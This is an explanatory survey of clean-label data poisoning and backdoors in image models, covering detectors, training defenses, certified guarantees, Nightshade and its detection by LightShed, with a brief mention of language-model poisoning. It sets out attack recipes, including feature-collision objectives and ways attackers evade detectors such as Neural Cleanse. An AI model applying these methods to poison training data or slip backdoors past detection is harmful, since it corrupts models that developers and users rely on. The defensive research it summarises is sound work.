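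In the main test, the attacker gave 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images a false label and varied the number of correctly labeled poisons. The last column shows the detection rate for MM-BD with the new penalty.

| Correctly labeled poisons | Attack success rate | Other classes misclassified | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 54% | 96% |
| 25 | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 25% | 70% |
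| 100 | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 150 | 89% | 12% | 46% |

The attack kept most of its strength but became harder to detect. With 50 correctly labeled poisons, Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 94% to 48%. On a vision transformer, the improved MM-BD's detection rate fell from 78% to 20%. A likely reason is that the model learns to respond to the patch only when the image also contains a cat, so the patch alone no longer produces an extreme score for "dog".

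Unlike a purely clean-label attacker, this one has to control some of the labels. Checking the labels against the images could therefore catch the 50 mislabeled cats, but someone who receives only the finished model cannot do this.

### When there is no trigger to find

A triggerless attack does not teach the model a pattern that works on many images, so Neural Cleanse has nothing to reconstruct and there is no reason for one class to have an extreme margin. Zhu, Ning and colleagues made this point in 2021 about attacks on one or a few chosen images, and proposed a separate detector for them. The error is hard to find because it affects a tiny region of feature space around an image the defender does not know. Even clean models misclassify some images, so finding one error would not prove that someone planted it.

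Defenders can also monitor the model while it is in use. *HalluProbe* suggests that checking inputs as they arrive may suit clean-label backdoors better than searching for poisoned training data, because the trigger has to appear in an input to activate the backdoor. It did not test this on clean-label attacks, and looking for triggers in inputs would not expose an attack that doesn't use one.

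## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

No detector can find poisons without assuming something about the data or the attack, because a planted pattern can look exactly like a natural one. But no theorem shows that practical detection is hopeless. A developer may be able to train a safe model without finding the poisons, and experiments suggest that attackers who avoid detection often create backdoors that are easier to remove. The theorems on safe training cover idealized learners, while the evidence on detecting and removing backdoors comes mainly from real neural networks.

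### Planted and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and kept the label "cat". A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify pictures of other subjects as cats when the researchers added a hat to them. An identical training set could have arisen without tampering if the cat pictures had come from owners who like to dress up their pets, so no analysis of the training set could show whether an attacker was involved.

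An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify a picture as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors.

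Statisticians can prove that some methods for handling outliers work, but the proofs depend on knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed, for example along a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so detectors rely on other assumptions. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisons lie apart from clean images in feature space, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Inverse self-paced learning, a 2021 defense, assumes that training on poisons does not help a model classify clean images. Training on clean-label poisons can help, though, because they are still usable examples of their class.

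Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples, not a formal impossibility proof, and their argument allows for detectors whose assumptions usually hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) does prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but planting them requires a malicious trainer with a secret key, not just someone who supplies images.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

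Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if one more example of it changes the model a lot. One more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while one more picture containing grass changes little. Let g(k) be the labeled class's average margin over the other classes, on images with the feature, when k training images have it. The feature's strength is

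s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin rises from 1.0 with 20 triggered images to 1.3 with 21, the trigger's strength at 20 is 0.3. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed amount, than any other feature found in the same number of images.

A working trigger must be strong at some point, because the margin is low without poisons and high with all of them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one. An attacker might still prefer the planted trigger because it can produce whichever class they want, while a natural feature such as a tennis ball only produces the answer "tennis ball".

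Their detector looks for images that strengthen one another:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which images were in that half. The weights estimate how much each training image helps the model classify each other image.
3. Search for groups of images that help one another most. An exact search is too slow, so the method runs an approximate one 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
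4. Discard the 10% of images that appear in these groups most often.

The researchers proved that the exact search returns all the poisons and no clean examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate enough. The approximate search has no such guarantee, so they tested it on CIFAR-10 with two versions of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor. The table shows how many triggered test images the retrained model classified correctly, so higher is better. The poisoning rates are presumably shares of the target class.

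| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial changes, 1.5% poisoned | 76% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| With adversarial changes, 5% poisoned | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Trigger only, 5% poisoned | 72% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Trigger only, 10% poisoned | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The new detector worked in all four tests, but it clearly outperformed the older methods in only one. Spectral signatures did much better here than against the hidden-trigger attack, so a screen that fails against one clean-label backdoor may still work against another. The new detector also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two to three percentage points.

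The assumption can fail when a backdoor is too easy to learn. In one test with false labels, half the training set contained enough poisons for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding another poison had almost no effect and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this, but the researchers diagnosed the problem using the true list of poisons, which a defender would not have.

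Every dataset has a strongest feature, so the method would also discard a tenth of a clean dataset. It does not apply to triggerless attacks.

### Safety without finding the poisons

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, ask how many test images an attacker could get misclassified, whether or not anyone can identify the poisons. Their attacker knows the training set S and the target, and may add any number of correctly labeled examples. For a learning method A that uses no randomness, the attackable rate is

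the probability, for a random test example (x, y), that some correctly labeled set P makes A(S ∪ P) misclassify x

P may be empty, so the attackable rate is never lower than the ordinary error rate, and it can be far higher even for a method that fits its training data perfectly.

Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the positive inputs, if any, form a single interval. Suppose also that there are none, so every training example is negative. One method predicts the smallest interval that fits the data, which stays empty however many negative examples are added. Another predicts the largest interval that contains no negative example. An attacker can target any number outside the training set by adding correctly labeled negative examples elsewhere until the largest gap is the one around the target. The second method then mislabels the target as positive. Its attackable rate is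 100%, while the first method's is zero.

Large-margin linear classifiers have a similar weakness. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Suppose all animals with x < 0 are dogs and all with x > 0 are fish, and the training set has one dog at (−2, 0) and one fish at (2, 0). The SVM finds the correct boundary, x = 0. The attacker then adds a real dog at (−0.5, 3). The old boundary would pass only 0.5 units from this dog, so the SVM moves the boundary to y = 2x, which is about 1.8 units from each of the three training examples.

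| Example | Position | Answer with x = 0 | Answer with y = 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dog | (−2, 0) | Dog | Dog |
| Original fish | (2, 0) | Fish | Fish |
| Poison, a real dog | (−0.5, 3) | Dog | Dog |
| Target, a real fish | (0.5, 3) | Fish | Dog |

Unlike the poison in the earlier feature-collision example, this one is classified correctly by a clean model, so comparing its label with the model's answer would not expose it. Another training fish at (1, 3) would have defeated this poison. But with hundreds of features, a training set is unlikely to contain an example near every possible target.

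### How much data safety requires

Blum and colleagues call a class of rules robustly learnable if, for any r and q above zero, some method and some finite amount of data keep the attackable rate at or below r with probability at least 1 − q. They assume that one rule in the class labels everything correctly. The table gives their main results for *m* training examples. The number of features is *n*, and γ is the width of the empty gap between the two classes, with inputs scaled to lie within about 1 unit of the origin. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a class of rules is by the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. O(·) leaves out a constant factor.

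| Rules or method | Correct examples the attacker may add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules, n ≥ 2, no gap | Any number | Not robustly learnable |
| Linear rules with gap γ | Any number | m = ((2/γ)ⁿ / r) × (n ln(2/γ) + ln(1/q)) is enough |
| Linear rules, γ = 1/8, n > 256, any method | Any number | For some data distribution, the average attackable rate exceeds r if m ≤ e^((n−1)/128) / (192r) |
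| SVM, γ = 1/8 | One | For some data distribution, the average attackable rate exceeds r if m < e^(n/128) / (768r) |
| Any class with VC dimension d | At most t | m = O((dt/r) log(dt/r) + (d/r) log(1/q)) is enough |
| A certain class with VC dimension 5d, any method | At most t | For some data distribution, the average attackable rate exceeds r if m < 3td / (64r) |

The two lower bounds for γ = 1/8 hold for r up to about 1/16, and the result in the last row holds for r up to 3/8.

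A class is much easier to protect if the overlap of any two of its positive regions is also a possible positive region. In that case, (21d + 16 ln(3/q)) / r examples are enough. The method labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data labels it positive, so adding correctly labeled examples can only enlarge the region it correctly labels positive.

The proof for linear rules without a gap uses two circles on a sphere. All the original examples lie on one circle and are positive. The attacker adds negative examples from a mirror-image circle that touches the first at the target. Two linear rules fit all these examples but give the target opposite labels. The examples don't determine which rule is correct, so the learner gets the target wrong half the time. This is an impossibility result, but the proof requires all the original data to lie exactly on the boundary.

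If there is a gap between the classes, safety is possible but may take a lot of data. With 2,048 features, as in Inception v3, and an attackable rate of 1%, the lower bounds are about 1.2 million examples for an SVM and 4.6 million for any method. With 512 features, as in ResNet-18, they fall to about 13 and 28 examples. These bounds are for the worst possible data distribution, so photographs may be much easier to protect.

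When the attacker can add at most *t* poisons, the amount of data needed grows almost in proportion to *t*. Blum and colleagues get the upper bound by splitting the training set into 10t + 1 blocks, training one model on each and taking a majority vote. The poisons can affect at most *t* blocks, so the vote is wrong only if at least 4t + 1 models trained on clean blocks are also wrong. The same guarantee holds if the poisons have false labels, so knowing that the labels are correct does not make the worst case fundamentally easier, though it can help with particular rules or methods.

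### When the attacker controls a share of the data

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies an attacker who can replace *b* of the *m* training examples with any others, including mislabeled ones. It proves that any hypothesis class learnable without an attack stays learnable if *b* grows more slowly than *m*. One of its methods trains on only √(m/b) randomly chosen examples, which probably include no poisoned ones.

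That method would be useless for CIFAR-10. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, it would train on ten images and still have up to a 10% chance of including a poison. The theorem guarantees that the method works with enough data, but not that any existing dataset is large enough.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who replaces a fixed share η of the training data. Suppose some rule in the class the learner chooses from is always right, and there are at least 1/η training examples. A suitable method then keeps the error under attack below c₁ηd, where c₁ is a fixed constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is. For any nontrivial class, some data distribution forces an error of at least c₂ηd or 1%, whichever is smaller, where c₂ is another fixed constant. In the worst case, collecting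 more data cannot bring the error below this limit unless the attacker's share falls.

These bounds are also hard to apply to real networks. A linear classifier on 2,048 features has a VC dimension of 2,049, so ηd is about 20 when 1% of the data is poisoned. The upper bound then exceeds 100% unless c₁ is below about 0.05, while the lower bound never exceeds 1%.

Gao and colleagues proved that, for linear rules in three dimensions, an attacker who changes any fixed share of the labels, however small, can cause errors on nearly all test points. The theorem covers only methods whose error on clean data approaches zero as they get more data. It does not apply to Hanneke and colleagues' method, which gives up that property by taking a vote among models that each train on a small sample. The attack also relies on false labels, so the theorem is not a result about clean-label poisoning.

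Gao and colleagues also attacked real models, including two kinds of neural network. More accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two common ways of limiting overfitting did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models that fit their training data more closely may be easier to mislead about a single example.

### What an attacker gives up to stay hidden

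Adding more poisoned examples usually strengthens a backdoor but can also make it easier to detect. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured this trade-off in real image networks. Detection here means recognizing that a finished model has a backdoor, not finding the poisoned images. The paper's detectability score is the chance that a detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

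The method repairs a model by retraining it on a small set of trusted images. This retraining keeps the weights close to their old values while pushing the classes toward new positions in feature space. The trusted images keep the ordinary classes working, but nothing preserves the link between the trigger and the target class. The repair stops before accuracy falls by more than two percentage points. To detect a backdoor, the method searches for a trigger that works on the original model but not on the repaired one.

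On CIFAR-10, repair with 500 trusted images, or 1% of the training set, reduced the success rate of each of the six attacks tested to 4% or less. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell from 98% to 1%, although its detectability was only 0.68. A defender could therefore remove this backdoor without first being sure it was there.

ImageNet was harder. The table gives attack success rates before repair and after repair with 1% or 2.5% of the training data.

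| Attack on ImageNet | Labels | Before repair | Detectability | After, 1% trusted | After, 2.5% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack | Correct | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | Correct | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 1% |
| Refool (simulated reflection) | Correct | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
| Visible patch | False | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| Blended picture | Some false | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
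| Adaptive patch | Some false | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |

The two attacks that were hardest to detect were also easy to repair. But Refool was easy to both detect and repair, so an attack that is easy to detect is not always hard to repair. The repair figures also come from single runs, and the correctly labeled ImageNet attacks needed each poisoned example to be repeated 50 times in training.

Varying the number of poisons tests the trade-off more directly. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that backdoors planted with more poisons were more likely to survive repair, whether or not the labels were correct. Correct labels did not always make a backdoor harder to detect. A visible patch on 750 correctly labeled images succeeded 60% of the time and had a detectability of 0.81, while an attack using five falsely labeled images succeeded 69% of the time and had a detectability of 0.56.

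They also designed an attack to survive their own repair. The attack splits the trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each poisoned image and uses several together at test time. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair with 5% trusted data, but it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled training could keep a success rate of at least 75% with a detectability of 0.66 or less.

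Repair was also less effective on CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text. With 1% trusted data and the same limit on lost accuracy, repair failed to remove most of the backdoors, although the detector still found them reliably.

These experiments show the trade-off but do not prove that it always holds, and they did not include newer clean-label backdoors such as Narcissus. The repair also depends on the trusted images being clean. Lukas and Kerschbaum did not test triggerless attacks, so it is unknown whether their repair would correct the error such an attack causes on its target image.

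## Can training be made safe without finding the poisons?

Developers can stop most published clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 without identifying the poisons. They change the training procedure, or process every training image, so that the faint alterations no longer have the effect the attacker calculated. This usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, and attackers who prepare for a defense often do better against it. Some defenses guarantee protection against any attacker, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantee covers only a handful of poisons.

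### Mixing and cutting the training images

Augmentation means varying the training images at random, and developers already use mild forms such as cropping and flipping. A stronger form, mixup, blends two images and their labels:

x_mix = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y_mix = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.6, mixup blends a poisoned dog image and a clean ship image into one labeled 60% dog and 40% ship, which shrinks a change of 16 in one of the dog image's pixel values to 9.6. Mixup also trains the network to change its output gradually between images, which makes it harder for an attacker to get one target image misclassified while similar images are still classified correctly. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, and cutout blanks a rectangle. MaxUp makes several varied copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

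*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods against gradient matching with 500 poisons and a bound of 16. A prepared attacker crafts the poisons on a network trained with the same defense. The last two rows show gradient limiting, a different approach.

| Training method | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Accuracy |
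|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Gradient limiting, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Gradient limiting, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Despite the paper's title, the methods that hardly affected accuracy let a prepared attacker succeed at least 60% of the time, and the strongest augmentations lowered accuracy by about five or six percentage points.

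CutMix was more useful against a visible patch, which it can cut apart. When every image of the target class carried the patch, CutMix lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 36%. It also raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognize that class. Mixup did not help in this test. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a larger drop in the success rate with CutMix, from 98.3% to 14.1% in its hardest setting.

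### Limiting each example's gradient

Gradient limiting restricts how far any one training example can move the weights. The usual method, DP-SGD, comes from privacy research, where the aim is to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. It shortens every gradient that exceeds a limit C and adds random noise to the result:

g_limited = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

If the limit C is 1, a poison's gradient of length 10 is scaled down to a tenth of its size, while an ordinary image's gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that a small limit, even without noise, could greatly reduce the success of attacks that use a single poison.

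But shortening a gradient does not change its direction, so hundreds of poisons with small, aligned gradients can still add up. Noise can mask their combined effect, but it also masks much of what the network should learn from ordinary images. In the table, the noisier version reduced accuracy by more than ten points.

Results conflict for transfer learning. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) reports that DP-SGD cut the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack to 7% with 93.9% accuracy. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same attack still succeeded in 85% of trials, even with so much noise that accuracy fell to 70%. The protection evidently depends on the training setup.

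### Training against simulated poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues' own defense attacks the network throughout training so that it learns to resist. For each small batch of images, the developer does the following:

1. Randomly assign about 75% of the images to act as poisons and the rest to act as targets.
2. Choose the most common label among the poisons as the wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poisons with five rounds of gradient matching aimed at that label.
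4. Train on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their correct labels.

This disrupts the last step of an attack, in which the network reclassifies the target to fit the poisons. When bullseye polytope poisons landed near a target, the defended network classified them as the target's class, as if they were mislabeled.

The researchers let the attacker craft poisons on a network with the same defense, but gradient matching's success rate still fell from 90% to 0%. Training against gradient matching also helped against other attacks, lowering the success rate of MetaPoison from about 70% to 10%, bullseye polytope from 100% to 0% and the hidden-trigger backdoor from 56% to 3%. Each figure for a triggerless attack comes from 20 trials, so the true rate could be above 10% even where the result was 0%.

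In a transfer-learning test, the defense lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and lengthened training from 8 minutes to 40. A milder version, with half of each batch acting as poisons, kept accuracy at 89.8% but let the bullseye polytope attack succeed 70% of the time. Part of the protection stays in the feature layers. When the researchers trained a base network this way and then retrained its last layer normally on poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials.

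### Adding protective noise

A gradient-matching poison works only if its pixels have almost exactly the values the attacker chose, because a small change can turn its gradient in another direction. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, exploit this by disturbing every training image. After five passes through the data, their defense, FrieNDs, looks for the noise ε that minimizes

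D_KL(f(x + ε) ‖ f(x)) − λ‖ε‖

while changing no pixel value by more than 16. The first term measures how much the noise changes the network's predicted probabilities, and the second rewards larger noise. The result is the largest disturbance that the network tolerates. FrieNDs then adds fresh random noise in every pass, which an attacker cannot predict.

In training from scratch, FrieNDs lowered the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 75% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. It took 37 minutes, compared with 4.5 hours for training against simulated poisons. FrieNDs was weaker in transfer learning, where the bullseye polytope attack still succeeded 35% of the time and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

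Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 83% to 22%, but only to about 31% when the attacker prepared for the noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that prepared attacks fail, since the difference between 22% and 31% is within the variation between runs. But that much variation could also hide a real improvement in the attack.

Their tests also leave some doubt about whether the optimized noise is needed. Uniform random noise alone, at twice the strength, stopped the gradient matching attack just as completely, and the model's accuracy was 91.6%. In Geiping, Fowl and colleagues' transfer-learning test, however, the bullseye polytope attack still succeeded 90% of the time against random noise alone.

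### Rebuilding every image

A generative model can redraw each training image and leave out the faint alterations. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) turns each CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors, replaces every vector with the closest of 512 learned ones, and rebuilds the image from those. The limited set of vectors can represent ordinary content but not the precise pattern a poison needs. A second network learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the generative model to produce sharp images. Without this second network, the images were blurry and accuracy fell.

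The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the data is poisoned, with accuracy in parentheses. PureGen is an earlier cleaning method, shown here in its diffusion version.

| Defense | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (94.8%) | 44% (94.9%) | 46% (89.8%) |
| FrieNDs | 0% (91.2%) | 8% (91.0%) | 8% (87.8%) |
| JPEG compression | 0% (90.0%) | 2% (92.9%) | 0% (90.4%) |
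| PureGen | 0% (90.9%) | 2% (91.0%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% (92.8%) | 2% (94.6%) | 0% (91.4%) |

Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the poisoned training set, so it needs no clean data. It is more than 50 times as fast as methods that clean each image in hundreds of steps. But ordinary JPEG compression stopped the attacks almost as well, so PureVQ-GAN's main advantage over JPEG is one to three points of accuracy. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the cleaning. Checkerboard's designers found that a coarser trigger could partly survive compression, so the attacks' low success rates may not last.

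### A guarantee from voting

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the model's answer on a given test image. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a proof by splitting the training images into groups, training a model on each group, and having the models vote, as in Blum and colleagues' method for a limited number of poisons. An image's group depends only on the sum of its pixel values, so a poison cannot move other images between groups.

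Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 for "bird" over "dog". Each poison an attacker adds enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote, making the result 34 to 16. Nine poisons can bring it to 26 to 24, and "bird" still wins. Ten can force a 25 to 25 tie, which a fixed rule settles.

Altering an image already in the collection can count as two changes, because the new pixel sum may put it in a different group. One model then loses the original and another gains the poison, so five altered images could force the same tie.

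On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the guarantee covered at least nine added or removed images, or four altered ones, for half the test images. Each model trained on only about 1,000 images, and the vote was right 70.2% of the time. Using 250 models lowered accuracy to 55.7% and the typical guarantee to five changes, because the weaker models agreed less often. Recognizing handwritten digits takes far less training data, so with 1,200 models, accuracy was still 95.9% and the guarantee reached 448 changes.

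Levine and Feizi also describe a version that withstands 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. It lets every model learn from all the pictures and divides only the labels among the models. This assumes that the pictures are trustworthy, which is false in a clean-label attack because the attacker alters the pictures.

The main guarantee covers any kind of poison, whether its labels are true or false. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. The method also inspired one of Gao and colleagues' learnability proofs.

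Later versions refine the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by giving each image to several models in a planned pattern. Run-off election (2023) still reached only 69–70% accuracy with 250 models when Hong and colleagues tested it. Better voting may add little more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the number of poisons any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, these voting schemes come within a constant factor of that limit, provided their models learn as much as possible from little data.

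### A guarantee from noise

Hong and colleagues certify the size of the alterations instead of the number of poisons. They add heavy random noise to every training image, remove it with a ready-made diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise and let the classifiers vote. If random noise this strong rarely changes the answer, a much smaller change cannot reverse it, even one an attacker chose. With high probability, the answer is safe as long as the total change to the training set is smaller than

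R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of classifiers that agree. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50% and 2.33 for 99%. When p is 99%, R is 0.58 for σ = 0.25 and 2.33 for σ = 1.

R limits the combined change to all the training images. Changing every value of one CIFAR-10 picture by 8 out of 255 uses up 1.74, and changing it by 16 uses up 3.48. Even at the stronger noise level, the guarantee would cover a single picture altered by 8 but not by 16. It also applies only to triggerless attacks, because a backdoor attacker changes the test image as well. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers to compute their certificates, and accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased.

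A developer who does not need the proof can denoise the data once and train one model. At σ = 0.1, this cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 100% to 0% and hardly affected accuracy. In training from scratch, it cut gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 9% but also lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%. Light denoising can also make an attack more successful. At the same σ, Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5% when the limit was on the total change to each poison instead of the change to each pixel value.

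### How far the guarantees reach

The table compares both guarantees with attacks on CIFAR-10. It uses the voting result that holds for half the test images and a denoising limit of 2.33. The total change for many poisons is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual changes, assuming each poison is changed as much as its bound allows.

| Attack | Altered images | Success without a defense | Within the voting guarantee? | Within the denoising guarantee? |
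|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1 | 74% | Yes | No, it is a backdoor |
| Checkerboard | 20 | 96% | No | No, it is a backdoor |
| Narcissus | 25 | 97% | No | No, it is a backdoor |
| Gradient matching, bound 8 | 500 | 75% | No | No, the total change is 39 |
| Gradient matching, bound 16 | 500 | 95% | No | No, the total change is 78 |

An attack that a guarantee doesn't cover can still fail. Gradient matching with 500 poisons, for example, succeeded only 10% of the time against run-off election. But neither method gives developers proof of safety against the usual budget of 1%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists certifiable defenses among the field's persistent gaps.

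Hong and colleagues found that attacks failed even where the researchers could not certify any protection. They suggest that either a more careful analysis would prove a stronger guarantee or current attacks use only part of the change their pixel limits allow. If the second explanation is right, the low success rates against the uncertified defenses are weak evidence that those defenses would stop a better attacker.

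## Does the problem extend to image generators and language models?

The problem extends to image generators and, in a somewhat different form, to language models. Artists can alter pictures while keeping the captions accurate, so that a generator trained on them draws the wrong thing. The best-known poisons for language models are visibly wrong or garbled, but in 2026 researchers changed language models' preferences with ordinary-looking answers that filters mostly failed to catch. Most of their tests used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples.

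### Correct labels without classes

An image generator learns from pictures with captions, not class labels. *The Alignment Illusion* counts an attack on such a model as clean-label if the caption matches the picture, such as a photograph of a dog in snow captioned "a dog running in snow". For a chatbot that learns from sample conversations, the nearest equivalent is a response that suits its prompt. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the text supplies its own labels, and a clean-label poison would be a document that reads normally.

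The standard for a correct caption or response is looser than for a class label. Many captions fit the same picture and many responses suit the same prompt, so an attacker can choose among them without making any training example incorrect.

### Nightshade

Poisoning even 1% of a generator's training data could take millions of pictures, but only a small part of the data concerns any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of the captions mention "dog", and over 92% of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04%. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, therefore attack one concept at a time. To make a generator draw cats when someone asks for dogs, their tool does the following:

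1. Choose captions that are clearly about dogs, together with the real photographs they describe.
2. Use a public image generator to produce typical pictures of cats.
3. Alter each dog photograph so that its features approach those of one of the cat pictures.

The third step minimizes

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖_LPIPS − p, 0)

Here x is the dog photograph, δ is the alteration, a is the cat picture, and F computes the features that the public generator uses. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people. The second term is zero until the visible difference exceeds the limit p, and α sets the penalty beyond that. This is a form of feature collision, with a generated cat in place of the target image. A generator trained on the altered photographs learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

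Using typical, generated cats makes the attack more efficient. Ordinary dog photographs vary so much that their effects partly cancel, while the poisons all push the model's weights in the same direction. In the team's tests, the attack took about 100 poisons with Nightshade and about 800 with Glaze, an older tool that disguises an artist's style. Simply giving cat pictures dog captions took roughly as many as Glaze.

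The team tested four generators, one trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures and three pretrained ones updated with 100,000 new pictures. According to an automatic classifier, 70–80% of pictures no longer showed the requested concept with 50 poisoned examples and over 84% with 200, compared with less than 8% for clean generators. When the attacker crafted the 200 poisoned examples using a different generator from the developer's, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

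Poisoning one concept also damages related ones, so a user cannot avoid the problem by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The table shows this for one generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Distance is how far apart two concepts are in the model's representation of text.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poisons | Success with 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
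| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Under 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Shan and colleagues also poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, and the generator then drew even unrelated subjects badly. This was no longer a small attack, since it used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones.

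The low counts depend on how many clean pictures of the concept the developer has. When the team trained a generator from scratch, the number of poisons needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures. That is probably too many for one artist, though many artists acting together could manage it.

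Standard filters missed more than half of the poisons. An alignment filter, which scores how well a caption fits its picture, caught 89% of cat pictures with dog captions but only 47% of Nightshade poisons, while flagging 10% of clean pictures. Removing pictures with a high training loss also caught 47%, at the same false-alarm rate. Either filter left 159 of the 300 poisons, enough for the attack to succeed. Replacing every caption with an automatic one hardly helped, because the captioning program still recognized a dog and wrote a caption about it.

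### Why a public tool is easier to detect

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app to discourage developers from using artists' pictures without permission. They argued that it would serve this purpose even if developers could detect every altered picture, because developers who discard those pictures are no longer training on them.

That argument fails if the developer can restore the pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public protection tools to make their own altered pictures, then trained a network to recognize and remove the alterations. The network identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

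*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains how LightShed works. Its network compresses a picture in a way that suppresses the subject, then reconstructs only the alteration. LightShed measures the entropy of this reconstruction, which is roughly how much varied detail it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the reconstruction from it.

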